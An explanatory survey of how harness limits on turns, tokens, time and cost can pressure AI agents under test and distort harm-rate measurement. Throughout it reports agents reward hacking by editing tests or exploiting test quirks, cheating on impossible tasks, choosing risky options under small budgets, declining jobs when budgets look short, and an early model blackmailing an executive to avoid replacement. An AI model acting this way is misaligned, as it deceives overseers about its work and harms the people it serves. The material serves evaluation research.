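# Turn limits, token budgets and timeouts as unintended pressure on AI agents under test

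## The limits an agent runs under and what it can know of them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or searching the web, rather than only writing an answer. Companies, government institutes and academics test agents to learn how capable they are and whether they do anything harmful while working. Every test runs inside software that caps how long the agent may continue, for example at 30 messages, a million tokens or an hour. Testers set these caps to control cost and to stop runs that are not making progress. Although the caps are rarely what a test is meant to study, they can affect its results, because an agent that expects to reach one may act differently and because nobody observes what an agent would have done after the cut-off.

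### One task from instruction to score

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a typical coding task in which the agent has to fix a program that lets people log in with the password field empty.

The model in an agent can only take in and produce text, and sometimes images. It handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Software called the harness does everything else. It passes messages to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, enforces limits and records the result. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and grades them. Either can impose limits, so "harness" here covers both.

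The harness first sends the model a system message with standing instructions and a user message with the task. The model replies with a request for the file that handles logins, and the harness reads the file and returns its contents. The model then requests a change to a few lines, and after that a run of the tests. The harness carries out each request and returns the result. One request and its result make up a tool cycle.

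Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a standard agent of this type. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, its loop continues until the model calls a tool named submit to signal that it has finished. The harness then grades the work, here by testing whether the program still accepts an empty password. The whole run, from the first instruction to the end, is called an episode.

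The model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation so far before each reply. Late cycles therefore use far more tokens than early ones.

### What each limit counts

The simplest limit is on the number of messages. In an example from UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, the cap is 30. Before each call to the model, Inspect counts the messages in the conversation and refuses the call if there are already 30. The system and user messages count as two, and each cycle with one tool call adds two more, the model's request and the tool's result. The conversation therefore reaches 30 messages after 14 cycles, and the agent cannot then write even a final answer. If the model makes two tool calls at a time, each cycle adds three messages and only nine complete cycles fit.

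When an agent reaches a limit, Inspect ends the episode and grades whatever exists, without reporting an error. UK AISI expects that work to be "nearly always" incorrect. A grader that checks the agent's final answer will find none, but one that tests a program the agent has repaired may still pass it.

Inspect can also cap turns, meaning replies by the model, and 30 turns allow about twice as much work as 30 messages. Other harnesses limit steps, a term with no fixed meaning. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, the step cap covers only the main conversation. If an agent hands part of its work to subagents, which are further model instances working under it, their calls don't count toward the cap. What happens when an agent reaches the cap also varies. The harness in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) ends any run that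 exceeds 250 steps and counts it as unresolved. An agent that has a working fix but is still double-checking it at the cap would fail under this rule, but would pass if the harness graded the code as it stands.

How much work a cap on total tokens allows depends on which tokens the harness counts. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example with three model replies of 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and two tool results of 2,800 and 1,200. Counting each new piece of text once gives 19,000 tokens. A harness that adds up input and output for every call, including the resent history, would count nearly 36,000. Counting only output gives 15,000. Inspect counts everything by default but can also count only output or use a weighted count. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights output tokens at twice as much as fresh input, and input that the provider has stored from an earlier call at a tenth as much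 as fresh input.

When the harness counts re-sent history toward the token limit, the gap between the tokens counted and the length of the transcript widens as the episode goes on. If every cycle adds the same amount of text, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of cycles, so doubling the token limit allows only about 1.4 times as many cycles.

A separate cap applies to the tokens in a single reply. A reply that reaches it breaks off, possibly in the middle of a tool call, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to send the request again with a higher cap. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), by contrast, a reply that hits the cap of 1,024 tokens ends the episode. Replies in successful episodes had a median of 152 tokens, so the cap left plenty of room for ordinary replies, but it was tight for some models whose reasoning counted towards it.

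The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, is a property of the model, but a harness can choose how to handle it. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of 200,000 or one million tokens for the company's models. Instructions, tool definitions, messages, tool results and the new reply must all fit. If the input alone is too long, the request fails with an error. If the reply fills the remaining space, it stops there. Inspect's standard agent ends the episode when the window is full, unless the tester chooses another option. One option is to drop old messages, but the conversation then keeps shrinking, so a message limit may never take effect. Another is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the history with a summary. Inspect triggers compaction by default at 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

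A time limit on a whole episode usually runs on the wall clock, so it includes time the agent spends waiting for the provider's busy servers. The same agent may therefore get fewer steps when the servers are busier. Inspect offers a "working limit" that leaves out most waiting, though UK AISI warns that it can undercount and recommends a wall-clock limit as a backstop. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 3,600 seconds for twelve research problems in physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. At the deadline, the harness cancels the agent's loop and grades whatever submission it finds.

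A timeout on a single command is much milder because the episode continues after the command stops. Inspect reports the timeout to the model, and UK AISI's *Custom Tools* lists it among the errors a model may recover from, for example by trying a different command. The harness in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows 1,800 seconds per command, gives this limit in the tool's description and returns an error code when a command exceeds it.

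Finally, a harness can convert tokens into money and cap the cost. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave an agent a market research task with a ten-cent limit. Anthropic's platform checks the cost only between requests, so the agent had spent twelve cents by the time it stopped. It had made eleven tool calls and was still gathering sources. The platform pauses a session at the cap and keeps its state, so when Avilla raised the limit to five dollars, the agent resumed and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. A grader scoring the run at the first pause would have recorded a failure, even though the agent later completed the task.

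Most studies combine several of these limits. One harness in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) sets limits of two million tokens, 7,200 seconds, 200 steps, 30,000 output tokens per call and 120 seconds per Python command. The first limit an agent reaches ends its episode, and which limit that is can depend on how fast the model runs and how many tokens it produces.

### Enforced or not, announced or not

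In a plain sense, an agent knows of a limit if the limit appears in the text the model receives. Enforcing a limit and telling the agent about it are separate choices, so there are four possible combinations.

Avanesyan and colleagues enforce caps of 3,600 seconds, one million tokens and 200 messages in their harness, and they state all three in the agent's instructions.

A tester can also enforce a limit without telling the agent. The default prompt for Inspect's standard agent includes a request for the best possible answer and instructions for submitting it, but no mention of any limit. If a tester adds the 30-message cap without changing that prompt, the agent has no information about the cap to plan with.

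Anthropic's task budgets, a commercial product, give the model a token limit without enforcing it. The model sees a running countdown but can overrun it, because the countdown is "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Anthropic warns that a model with a budget of 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours may decline the job, shrink it drastically or stop early. The warning comes from a vendor and gives no rates, but it indicates that announcing a limit can change behaviour even when the limit is not enforced.

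A limit that is neither enforced nor announced is effectively no limit. The limit of 200 tool calls that Avanesyan and colleagues declare in their run files comes close to this. The agent is not told the figure, and the limit never stops an episode, because every tool call adds messages and the episode reaches the message limit first.

| | Announced | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforced** | Can end the episode; can act as pressure | Can end the episode; acts as pressure only if the agent infers or expects it |
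| **Not enforced** | Cannot end the episode; can act as pressure | No effect of its own |

Any enforced limit can cause truncation, which means that an episode ends before the agent has finished or stopped by itself. This can happen whether or not the agent knows about the limit. Pressure is a change in what the agent does because it believes that time, steps or tokens are short. The term implies nothing about feelings. The belief can be false, and the agent can form it without being told about a limit. It might infer a limit from a command that timed out, or training might have taught it that episodes tend to end after a certain number of steps. Hiding a limit therefore makes pressure less likely but does not rule it out.

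Tests often limit an agent's budget and tell it about the limit at the same time, so comparing tight and loose budgets cannot separate the two effects. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on coding agents that holds the enforced token budget fixed and varies only whether the agent is told about it. The hypothesis is that telling the agent keeps its success rate equal or higher and reduces wasted token use. The experiment measures success, token use and stability between runs, so it concerns performance more than harm, but the same design would work for unsafe behaviour.

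Announcements also differ in how much information they give. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), some negotiating agents are told the total time once, at the start, while others see the remaining seconds at every turn. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* can look up their remaining time and tokens with a tool, which helps only if they use it. What an agent is told can also depend on the model. According to Anthropic, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive updates on their remaining context window, so swapping one Claude model for another in an unchanged harness can hide a limit that was previously announced.

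An agent may not change its behavior even when it can see its limits. Two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) could check their tokens, computing budget and clock at any time, and the logs record frequent checks of at least one of these. Both still spent less than half of the money allotted for tokens. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Raising the search budget from 30 to 100 hardly affected a standard search agent in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), which made 13.77 searches on average with the smaller budget and 14.24 with the larger.

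### Workarounds, unsafe actions and harm rates

A workaround is an action that reaches the stated goal in a way the rules forbid or the designer did not intend. In an airline customer service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer. Reward hacking is a workaround aimed at the score. In the login task, the agent could leave the hole open and edit the test so that it always passes.

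An unsafe action is one that a study counts as harmful or as breaking a safety rule, whether or not it helps with the task. For example, if the instructions for the login task forbid any change to the live user database, deleting accounts from it is unsafe. The harm rate is normally the share of episodes with at least one recorded unsafe action. If 12 out of 100 episodes include such an action, the rate is 12%, even if the agent in one of them deleted accounts five times.

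Limits could affect such a rate in two ways. They could change the agent's behaviour, so that an agent which believes it is running out of turns, tokens or time deletes accounts it would otherwise have left alone. They could also change the measurement, because an agent that would have deleted the accounts at step 40 counts as safe if the harness stops it at step 30.

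## Why a short remaining budget can make a workaround the better choice

In the login task, repairing the program takes many steps, while editing the test takes one or two. As the agent uses up its steps, it becomes less likely to finish the repair, but its chance of passing by editing the test hardly changes. An agent that picks the option more likely to pass could therefore switch from the repair to the edit without anything like panic.

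### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show the logic. Completing the task is worth 1 to the agent and failing is worth 0, where these values only describe how the agent ranks outcomes. The honest route succeeds with probability 0.9 if 40 steps remain, 0.5 if 10 remain and 0.1 if 3 remain. The workaround succeeds with probability 0.95 in all three cases but carries a penalty of 0.3, which could represent the risk of detection or a trained tendency to follow rules. The workaround is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65.

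The honest route is better with 40 steps left, but the workaround is better with 10 or 3. If the honest route's chance of success falls linearly between 40 and 10 steps, the workaround becomes the better choice at about 21 steps.

The agent's choice depends on how many steps it believes it has. An agent that has 40 but believes it has 10 takes the workaround, and one that has three but believes it has 40 carries on honestly until the harness stops it. A hidden limit could still act as pressure, because an agent that is unsure whether it has 40 steps or 10 switches to the workaround once it puts the chance of 10 above 62.5%.

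In this example, the number of remaining steps matters only for agents whose penalty for using the workaround is between 0.05 and 0.85. Above that range, the workaround is the worse choice even with three steps left, and below it, the workaround is the better choice even with 40.

The calculation so far assumed that the agent either succeeds or fails, but it can also report honestly that the task is unfinished. If it keeps a step in reserve for this report, the value of the honest route is the chance of success plus the chance of not succeeding multiplied by the value of the report. The table shows this total for three values of the report, with the value of the workaround fixed at 0.65.

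| Steps left | Honest route, report worth 0 | Honest route, report worth 0.4 | Honest route, report worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

If an honest report of an unfinished task is worth 0.4, that is enough to deter the agent from the workaround with 10 steps left but not with three, when the report would have to be worth more than about 0.61. Many tests grade an unfinished task as a failure, so the report is worth nothing. Truncation can have the same effect, because an agent that does not anticipate the cap is cut off before it can report.

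Training may also give an agent no reward for reporting that it could not finish. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that when training rewards only a matching final answer, guessing an answer and then checking it always beats giving up. The paper leaves testing this to later work.

Experiments suggest that agents cheat less when they have an honest way to end a task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When agents could flag a faulty task for a human and end the episode there, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

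*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 small tasks of the same kind. Five of the models cheated in 88% of episodes. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the instructions that gave the specification priority over the tests and said that reporting a conflict between them was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in 280 comparable episodes with this sentence. Because the sentence also set the priority, the result does not show how much permission to report mattered on its own.

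Outside coding, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that explicitly allowing agents to quit made them safer and only slightly less helpful. Neither coding experiment varied the number of steps left. Both used tasks that agents could not complete honestly, and an agent approaches the same situation as its steps run out.

### The survival-bandit model

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a version in which the agent can continue only while it has a positive budget. After each round the budget changes as follows:

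new budget = old budget + max(−old budget, reward)

The maximum means that a bad outcome can take away no more than the agent has. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and earns nothing further. An agent with a budget of 10 therefore experiences a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. This gives the clipped reward, which is max(−budget, reward) while the budget is positive and zero afterwards. The agent plans with this clipped figure:

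value of an action = expected clipped reward now + expected value of later rounds, counting only outcomes that leave the budget above zero

The paper calls the first term limited liability, a phrase from company law, where shareholders of a bankrupt company lose only what they put in. This term favours risk because the agent ignores the part of a loss that exceeds its budget. The second term, survival, favours caution because an agent that runs out of budget forfeits all later rewards.

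The paper's main example is an assistant that answers a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the conversation ends if it reaches zero. A satisfied reaction is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has three options:

- Asking for more detail always gets a neutral reaction, so its expected reward is 1.
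- A moderate answer satisfies the person 90% of the time and dissatisfies them 10% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- An extremely detailed answer satisfies the person 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied 5% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

The moderate answer is clearly best for the person. If the budget is 10 and one round remains, both losses shrink to 10 for the assistant. The moderate answer is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the assistant, and the extreme one is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. Asking for more detail is still worth 1. The assistant therefore chooses the extreme answer, and the person bears the 5% risk of losing 100.

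A larger penalty would not help, because with only 10 to lose, the assistant treats a loss of 1,000 exactly like a loss of 100. In the model, a higher reward for a safe action does help, provided that this action shares no outcomes with the risky one. Asking for more detail meets this condition because it leads only to a neutral reaction. Giving credit for an honest report is the same remedy.

### Low budgets can also favour caution

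In this model, a low budget favours risk when few rounds remain and caution when many do. According to Theorem 3, an agent with a small enough budget and few enough rounds left picks the action with the best upside, weighing the good outcomes by their probability and ignoring how bad the others are. According to Theorem 1, an agent with a small budget picks the action most likely to keep it going for another round, provided that the gain in its chance of survival is large enough compared with the reward it gives up and with the variation in what later rounds could bring. When many rounds remain, a small gain is usually enough because so much future reward is at stake. An agent with a large budget maximises expected reward.

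A coin game in the paper's appendix shows how the better first choice can depend on the number of rounds left. The player starts with $1. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money has to stop. If three rounds remain, starting with the golden coin and playing as well as possible afterwards leaves the player with $6.88 on average, against $6.50 for starting with the silver coin. If ten rounds remain, choosing silver every time leaves the player with $11 for certain. Choosing gold once and silver afterwards gives an even chance of ending with $20 or nothing, which averages $10.

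Jarne Ornia and colleagues asked five language models for their first move in this game. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which work through a problem at length before answering, chose gold. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver, and so did the reasoning models when the prompt told them to answer fast and not to think.

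The pattern fits the theory, but the paper offers it only as a qualitative illustration. The prompt told the models that they were rational players maximising expected returns, so the test shows whether they could find the risky option more than whether they would take it unprompted. The written reasoning does not always support the choice. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose silver using a calculation that left out limited liability in the last round. In the three-round game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold after a "careful calculation" that it did not show. All five models are much weaker than those of late 2026. If the theory is right, models that plan better should find the risky option more often.

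### Where the model fits badly

The budget in this theory is accumulated reward. Good choices raise it, and an agent with little left can recover by choosing safe options. Steps and tokens only decrease, unless the tester grants more. With a step limit, the number of steps left is both the budget and the horizon, so an agent cannot have a low budget and a long horizon at once. The theory's prediction that such an agent will be cautious therefore has no direct counterpart. A token limit comes closer, since an agent can spread a small allowance over more steps by writing less, but the cautious action is then the one that uses fewer tokens, which is not necessarily the safe one. The theory also leaves out one of the responses Anthropic warns of, that a model with too few tokens for a job may decline it.

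An older study, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), fits step limits better. It trained simple agents, not language models, on a driving task in which the only reward comes from reaching an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, overtaking is better, at 0.8 against 0.5. With two steps left, staying in the queue first is better. Staying once and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking immediately and trying again if the car has neither moved nor crashed gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their risks to it, while agents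 without it settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

One task in the same study resembles limited liability. A jump earns a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap that subtracts 1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump, because the episode ends before the trap subtracts anything. An AI agent that considers only its score at the end of the episode would have the same reason to disregard damage that appears after that.

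Jarne Ornia and colleagues also assume a perfect planner that knows the probability and reward of every outcome, but real agents judge their own prospects poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five language models working on tasks, replayed the runs to them and asked at each turn how much more budget they would need, or whether success had become impossible. The models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it in all twenty combinations of model and task environment. In runs that failed, they mostly still expected to succeed after using 60% of the budget, and they tended to recognise failure only in the last 20%. An agent that puts its chance of honest success at 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will switch to a workaround later than the calculation predicts, if it switches at all.

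### Habits from training and imitation of people

An agent could behave differently near a limit out of habit, without weighing any options. Developers train agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly and reinforcing whatever earned a reward. They run these attempts inside harnesses that have their own limits, so an agent could learn to wrap up, skip checks or take shortcuts at the point where its training episodes usually ended.

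Limits in training are often tighter than those in testing. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with at most 60 turns and tested them with 150. Training episodes in their baseline run averaged 52 turns, close to the cap. The agents tested their own code 44% to 57% fewer times in the second pass through the training tasks than in the first, depending on the training method. They may have learned that checking uses up turns they need, but the paper does not establish the cause, and each figure comes from a single training run.

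*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the advantage of trained agents over untrained ones shrinks under tight turn limits and reverses on some tasks, even where many more tasks could be solved within the limit. Training may have fitted the agents' habits to a larger budget.

Developers can also deliberately train agents to respond to budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small models their total and remaining budget at every turn. Both still overspent often before training. Training that penalised overspending made them succeed more often within the budget, including with budgets and a set of tasks they had not trained on. Some of what they learned was harmless, such as fitting more requests to other software into each step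 when the budget was tight. The better agents averaged about 1.9 requests per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32 steps. The harshest penalty ranked any failure within the budget above any success that exceeded it, and the researchers suspect that this made agents hesitant near the limit. They did not measure unsafe actions, but they note that the developers of some frontier models use similar penalties.

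The other possibility is that the model is imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, in which people rush, cut corners and make excuses as a deadline approaches. A model could reproduce this behavior even if it had never trained under a limit.

Ozer and Nti gave seven models written workplace dilemmas, under pressure ranging from none through time pressure to a threat of shutdown. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. When the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration, they chose it in 64 of 700, and each step up in pressure raised the odds of a shortcut by 40%. Answers that chose the shortcut contained an average of 3.23 kinds of excuse, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. Ozer and Nti think the models probably learned these excuses from human text.

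This shows that models can play a person under pressure when the prompt asks them to, but not that they do so unasked. Nearly all the shortcuts came from two of the seven models. The written answers also didn't predict what the models did as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories to find an internal signal for a task going badly. In some models, this signal rises before cheating. It grows with the number of reported failures but not with the number of seconds a test took.

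### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about an agent that trained with a cap of 60 turns and now works under an announced and enforced cap of 150. If shortcuts come from habit, they should become more common as the agent approaches turn 60, although 90 turns remain. If the agent is weighing its options, shortcuts should increase towards turn 150, or whenever it comes to believe that few turns are left, with no particular change at turn 60. They should also become rarer if the tester gives more credit for an honest report, and an agent with more room to reason should respond more strongly to both the shrinking budget and the added credit.

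If an agent takes shortcuts because it imitates people under deadline pressure, the wording of the limit should matter more than the number of turns left. A message that a furious client needs the work tonight should produce more shortcuts than a plain counter, even with the same number of turns left. If the agent instead weighs its options, the client's mood should make no difference, unless the agent takes the message as a sign that it has less time or that the reward has changed.

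Habit and choice are harder to separate when developers have trained an agent on many announced budgets, as Lamb and colleagues did. Such an agent may respond sensibly to a budget it has never seen without comparing its options. To tell the two apart, a tester could keep the number of turns fixed and change the rewards stated in the instructions, for example by saying that an honest partial result earns 70% of the credit. An agent that compares its options should immediately take fewer shortcuts, while one that follows a habit tied to the turn counter should carry on as before.

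## Step counters, token budgets and warnings

The number of steps or tokens an agent believes it has left may affect whether it keeps working honestly or looks for a shortcut. A harness can state the limit once at the start, show a running counter, or send a warning near the end.

If a limit such as "you may run 50 commands" is stated only at the start, the agent has to keep count itself. It can count its commands by looking back through the conversation, as long as the harness has not dropped any of it. Tokens are much harder to count, because the text doesn't show how many it used. A counter solves this problem, but it also shows the budget at every step, even when plenty is left. A late warning avoids that, but the agent cannot plan around a limit it learns about only when most of the budget is gone.

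Warnings are also hard to study because only long episodes contain one, and an episode is often long because the agent is struggling. If agents cheat more after a warning, the difficulty of the task could be the reason. A tester can avoid this problem by deciding at random, when a warning is due, whether to show it to the agent.

### Counters that the provider supplies

Some agents see a token counter that the tester did not add. Anthropic states the size of the context window, 200,000 tokens, in the system message of every request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. After each tool call, the model also receives a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". This line is labeled "system warning" even when, as here, more than 80% of the window is free.

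Anthropic's servers add these lines automatically, so an agent may see a countdown even when the tester has kept a limit hidden. The countdown covers only the context window, so it can mislead the agent about other limits. If a harness has a hidden cap of 40,000 tokens, the agent could read that 165,000 remain shortly before the harness stops it.

Newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, receive a countdown only if the developer sets an advisory task budget. It covers the model's work in response to one user message and updates as the model thinks and writes. Anthropic intends the countdown to help the model finish in an orderly way, for example by summarising its findings, instead of stopping mid-action.

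Thinking tokens count towards the budget, and models that choose how much to think do less of it as the budget runs down. An agent could therefore think less about a risky command late in an episode than about the same command at the start. Anthropic gives no measurements of how this affects safety.

The countdown can also be wrong, which leaves the agent planning with a figure its developer did not choose. It can be too high when a developer's own code replaces old messages with a summary. Anthropic's servers then have no record of the tokens already spent, so the countdown returns to the full amount unless the developer passes on the remainder. It can be too low after a user sends a follow-up message, which should start a fresh budget. The countdown currently still subtracts any earlier history left in the conversation.

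### Warnings that led agents to give up

The harness for Hermes Agent, an assistant from the AI company Nous Research, limits the number of iterations, or rounds of calling the model and running the tools it requests. The harness used to insert warnings into tool results after 70% and 90% of the permitted iterations, with the words "Provide your final response NOW". According to a change note published with Nous Research's *Quickstart*, these warnings caused models to abandon complex tasks too early, and the developers removed them.

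With a cap of 90 iterations, the warnings came after 63 and 81, so an agent that stopped at the second warning gave up nine iterations. Under the new arrangement, the agent receives no warning while it works. Once it has used all 90 iterations, the harness prompts it for a summary and allows one extra model call to write it, so the agent can still report that the task is unfinished.

The case shows that a warning can do damage in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence about pressure, because an agent that stops after reading "Provide your final response NOW" may just be following an instruction. The change note includes no rates, and the same update fixed two other faults that had made agents stop mid-task, so any improvement could have come from those fixes.

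Documentation does not reliably show what an agent was told about its budget, so a tester has to read the messages the model received. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* still describes "budget pressure hints" near the end of a run, which conflicts with the change note. The document also describes a single iteration budget that the main agent shares with its subagents, so the main agent can run short because of work it delegated.

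### The Budget Tracker

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* reports the most detailed test of a counter. In its experiments, a standard search agent made hardly any use of a larger budget. The researchers suspected that the agent lacked information about its remaining budget, and they built a small addition to the harness called the Budget Tracker.

In the main experiments, the agent answers difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. It has one budget for searches and another for pages. After each tool result, the tracker inserts a short block that lists the amount used and the amount remaining for each tool. The opening instructions explain the block and advise the agent how to behave at four levels:

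| Budget remaining | Searches at a time | Pages at a time | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | Close the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10%, or one budget empty | 1 in total, and only if essential | Counted in the same single call | Avoid the depleted tool |

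At the lowest level, an agent that is still uncertain and cannot use its tools is told to answer "None". This lets the agent fail honestly, but it earns nothing for doing so because only correct answers count.

With 100 searches and 100 pages available, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Each accuracy figure is an average of three runs, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6% on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching.

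The effect was larger under some of the tighter limits. The researchers also tried the tracker on customer service conversations and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix faults in real software. The table lists results without the tracker first, then with it.

| Task and model | Limit | Success | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 searches and 10 pages | 10.3% → 12.8% | 8.5 → 9.6 | 5.2¢ → 6.8¢ |
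| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 calls | 47.8% → 55.5% | 6.3 → 5.4 | 2.6¢ → 2.7¢ |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 calls | 36.8% → 55.4% | 46.0 → 45.7 | 18.5¢ → 18.9¢ |

Cost went up slightly in all three cases. The researchers' headline saving of 31% comes from comparing the search agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 to the plain agent with a budget of 100. The two were about equally accurate, at 12.8% and 12.6%, but the agent with the tracker cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. Adding the tracker without lowering the limit is unlikely to save money.

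The coding result is the most striking because the agents solved far more tasks with almost the same number of calls. The researchers credit better decisions about how to use each call, but part of the gain may simply come from agents seeing the cap approaching and submitting their repairs in time. Without the tracker, raising the limit from 50 calls to 60 increased success from 36.8% to 53.2%, which suggests that the cap was stopping many agents shortly before they finished.

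These results do not suggest that the agents gave up. In the search task, the agent with the tracker did more work under the same limit. However, the researchers measured accuracy, tool use and cost, not unsafe behaviour. Their accuracy score is the same for an invented answer and an honest "None", so it cannot show whether agents guessed more as the budget ran out. The coding score also cannot show whether an agent skipped its own checks to save calls.

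The tracker also combines a counter with advice. An agent that sends a single query when 20% of its budget remains is following the advice, and might have behaved differently if it had seen only the counter. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to compare agents that see only the counter with agents that see both. The results support telling agents about their budgets when the goal is to complete more tasks. They don't show how a counter alone affects an agent that has a workaround available.

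### The "desperate" vector

A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings has led some people to expect that budget counters make agents cheat. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers, called a vector, that goes with a particular concept. A vector can be more or less active at each point in the text.

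In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for 171 emotion words, among them "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences it, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

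The vector for "desperate" is the average of the activations over all the desperate stories minus the average over all the emotions, with patterns common in emotionally neutral text removed. It makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely in the model's output.

The vector represents the concept of desperation, regardless of who is desperate. It is active when the model reads someone else's desperate email, and can also be active when the model writes about its own situation. The Anthropic researchers stress that this does not show that the model feels anything.

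Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the vector becoming active deep into a coding session, when Claude noticed how quickly it was using up its token budget. The model reasoned, "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks." The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* quotes this line and treats the response as useful adaptation. Nothing in the quoted reasoning suggests cheating.

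The evidence on cheating comes from coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. One task required a function that summed lists of numbers within a time limit no honest solution could meet. Claude's first attempt was correct but too slow. After further failures, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a much faster calculation. It used this shortcut and passed the tests, although the function would not work for lists in general. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed.

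A vector that rises before cheating could be a by-product of whatever causes the cheating. To check, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations while it worked. Steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking across a set of similar impossible tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The rate ranged from about 5% to about 70%, depending on the strength and direction of steering with the "desperate" vector.

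Steering also changed behaviour in a test where the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. In the example Anthropic describes, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain". The model faced both a deadline and the threat of replacement, so the example cannot show how much the deadline mattered. According to Anthropic, the released model rarely behaves this way.

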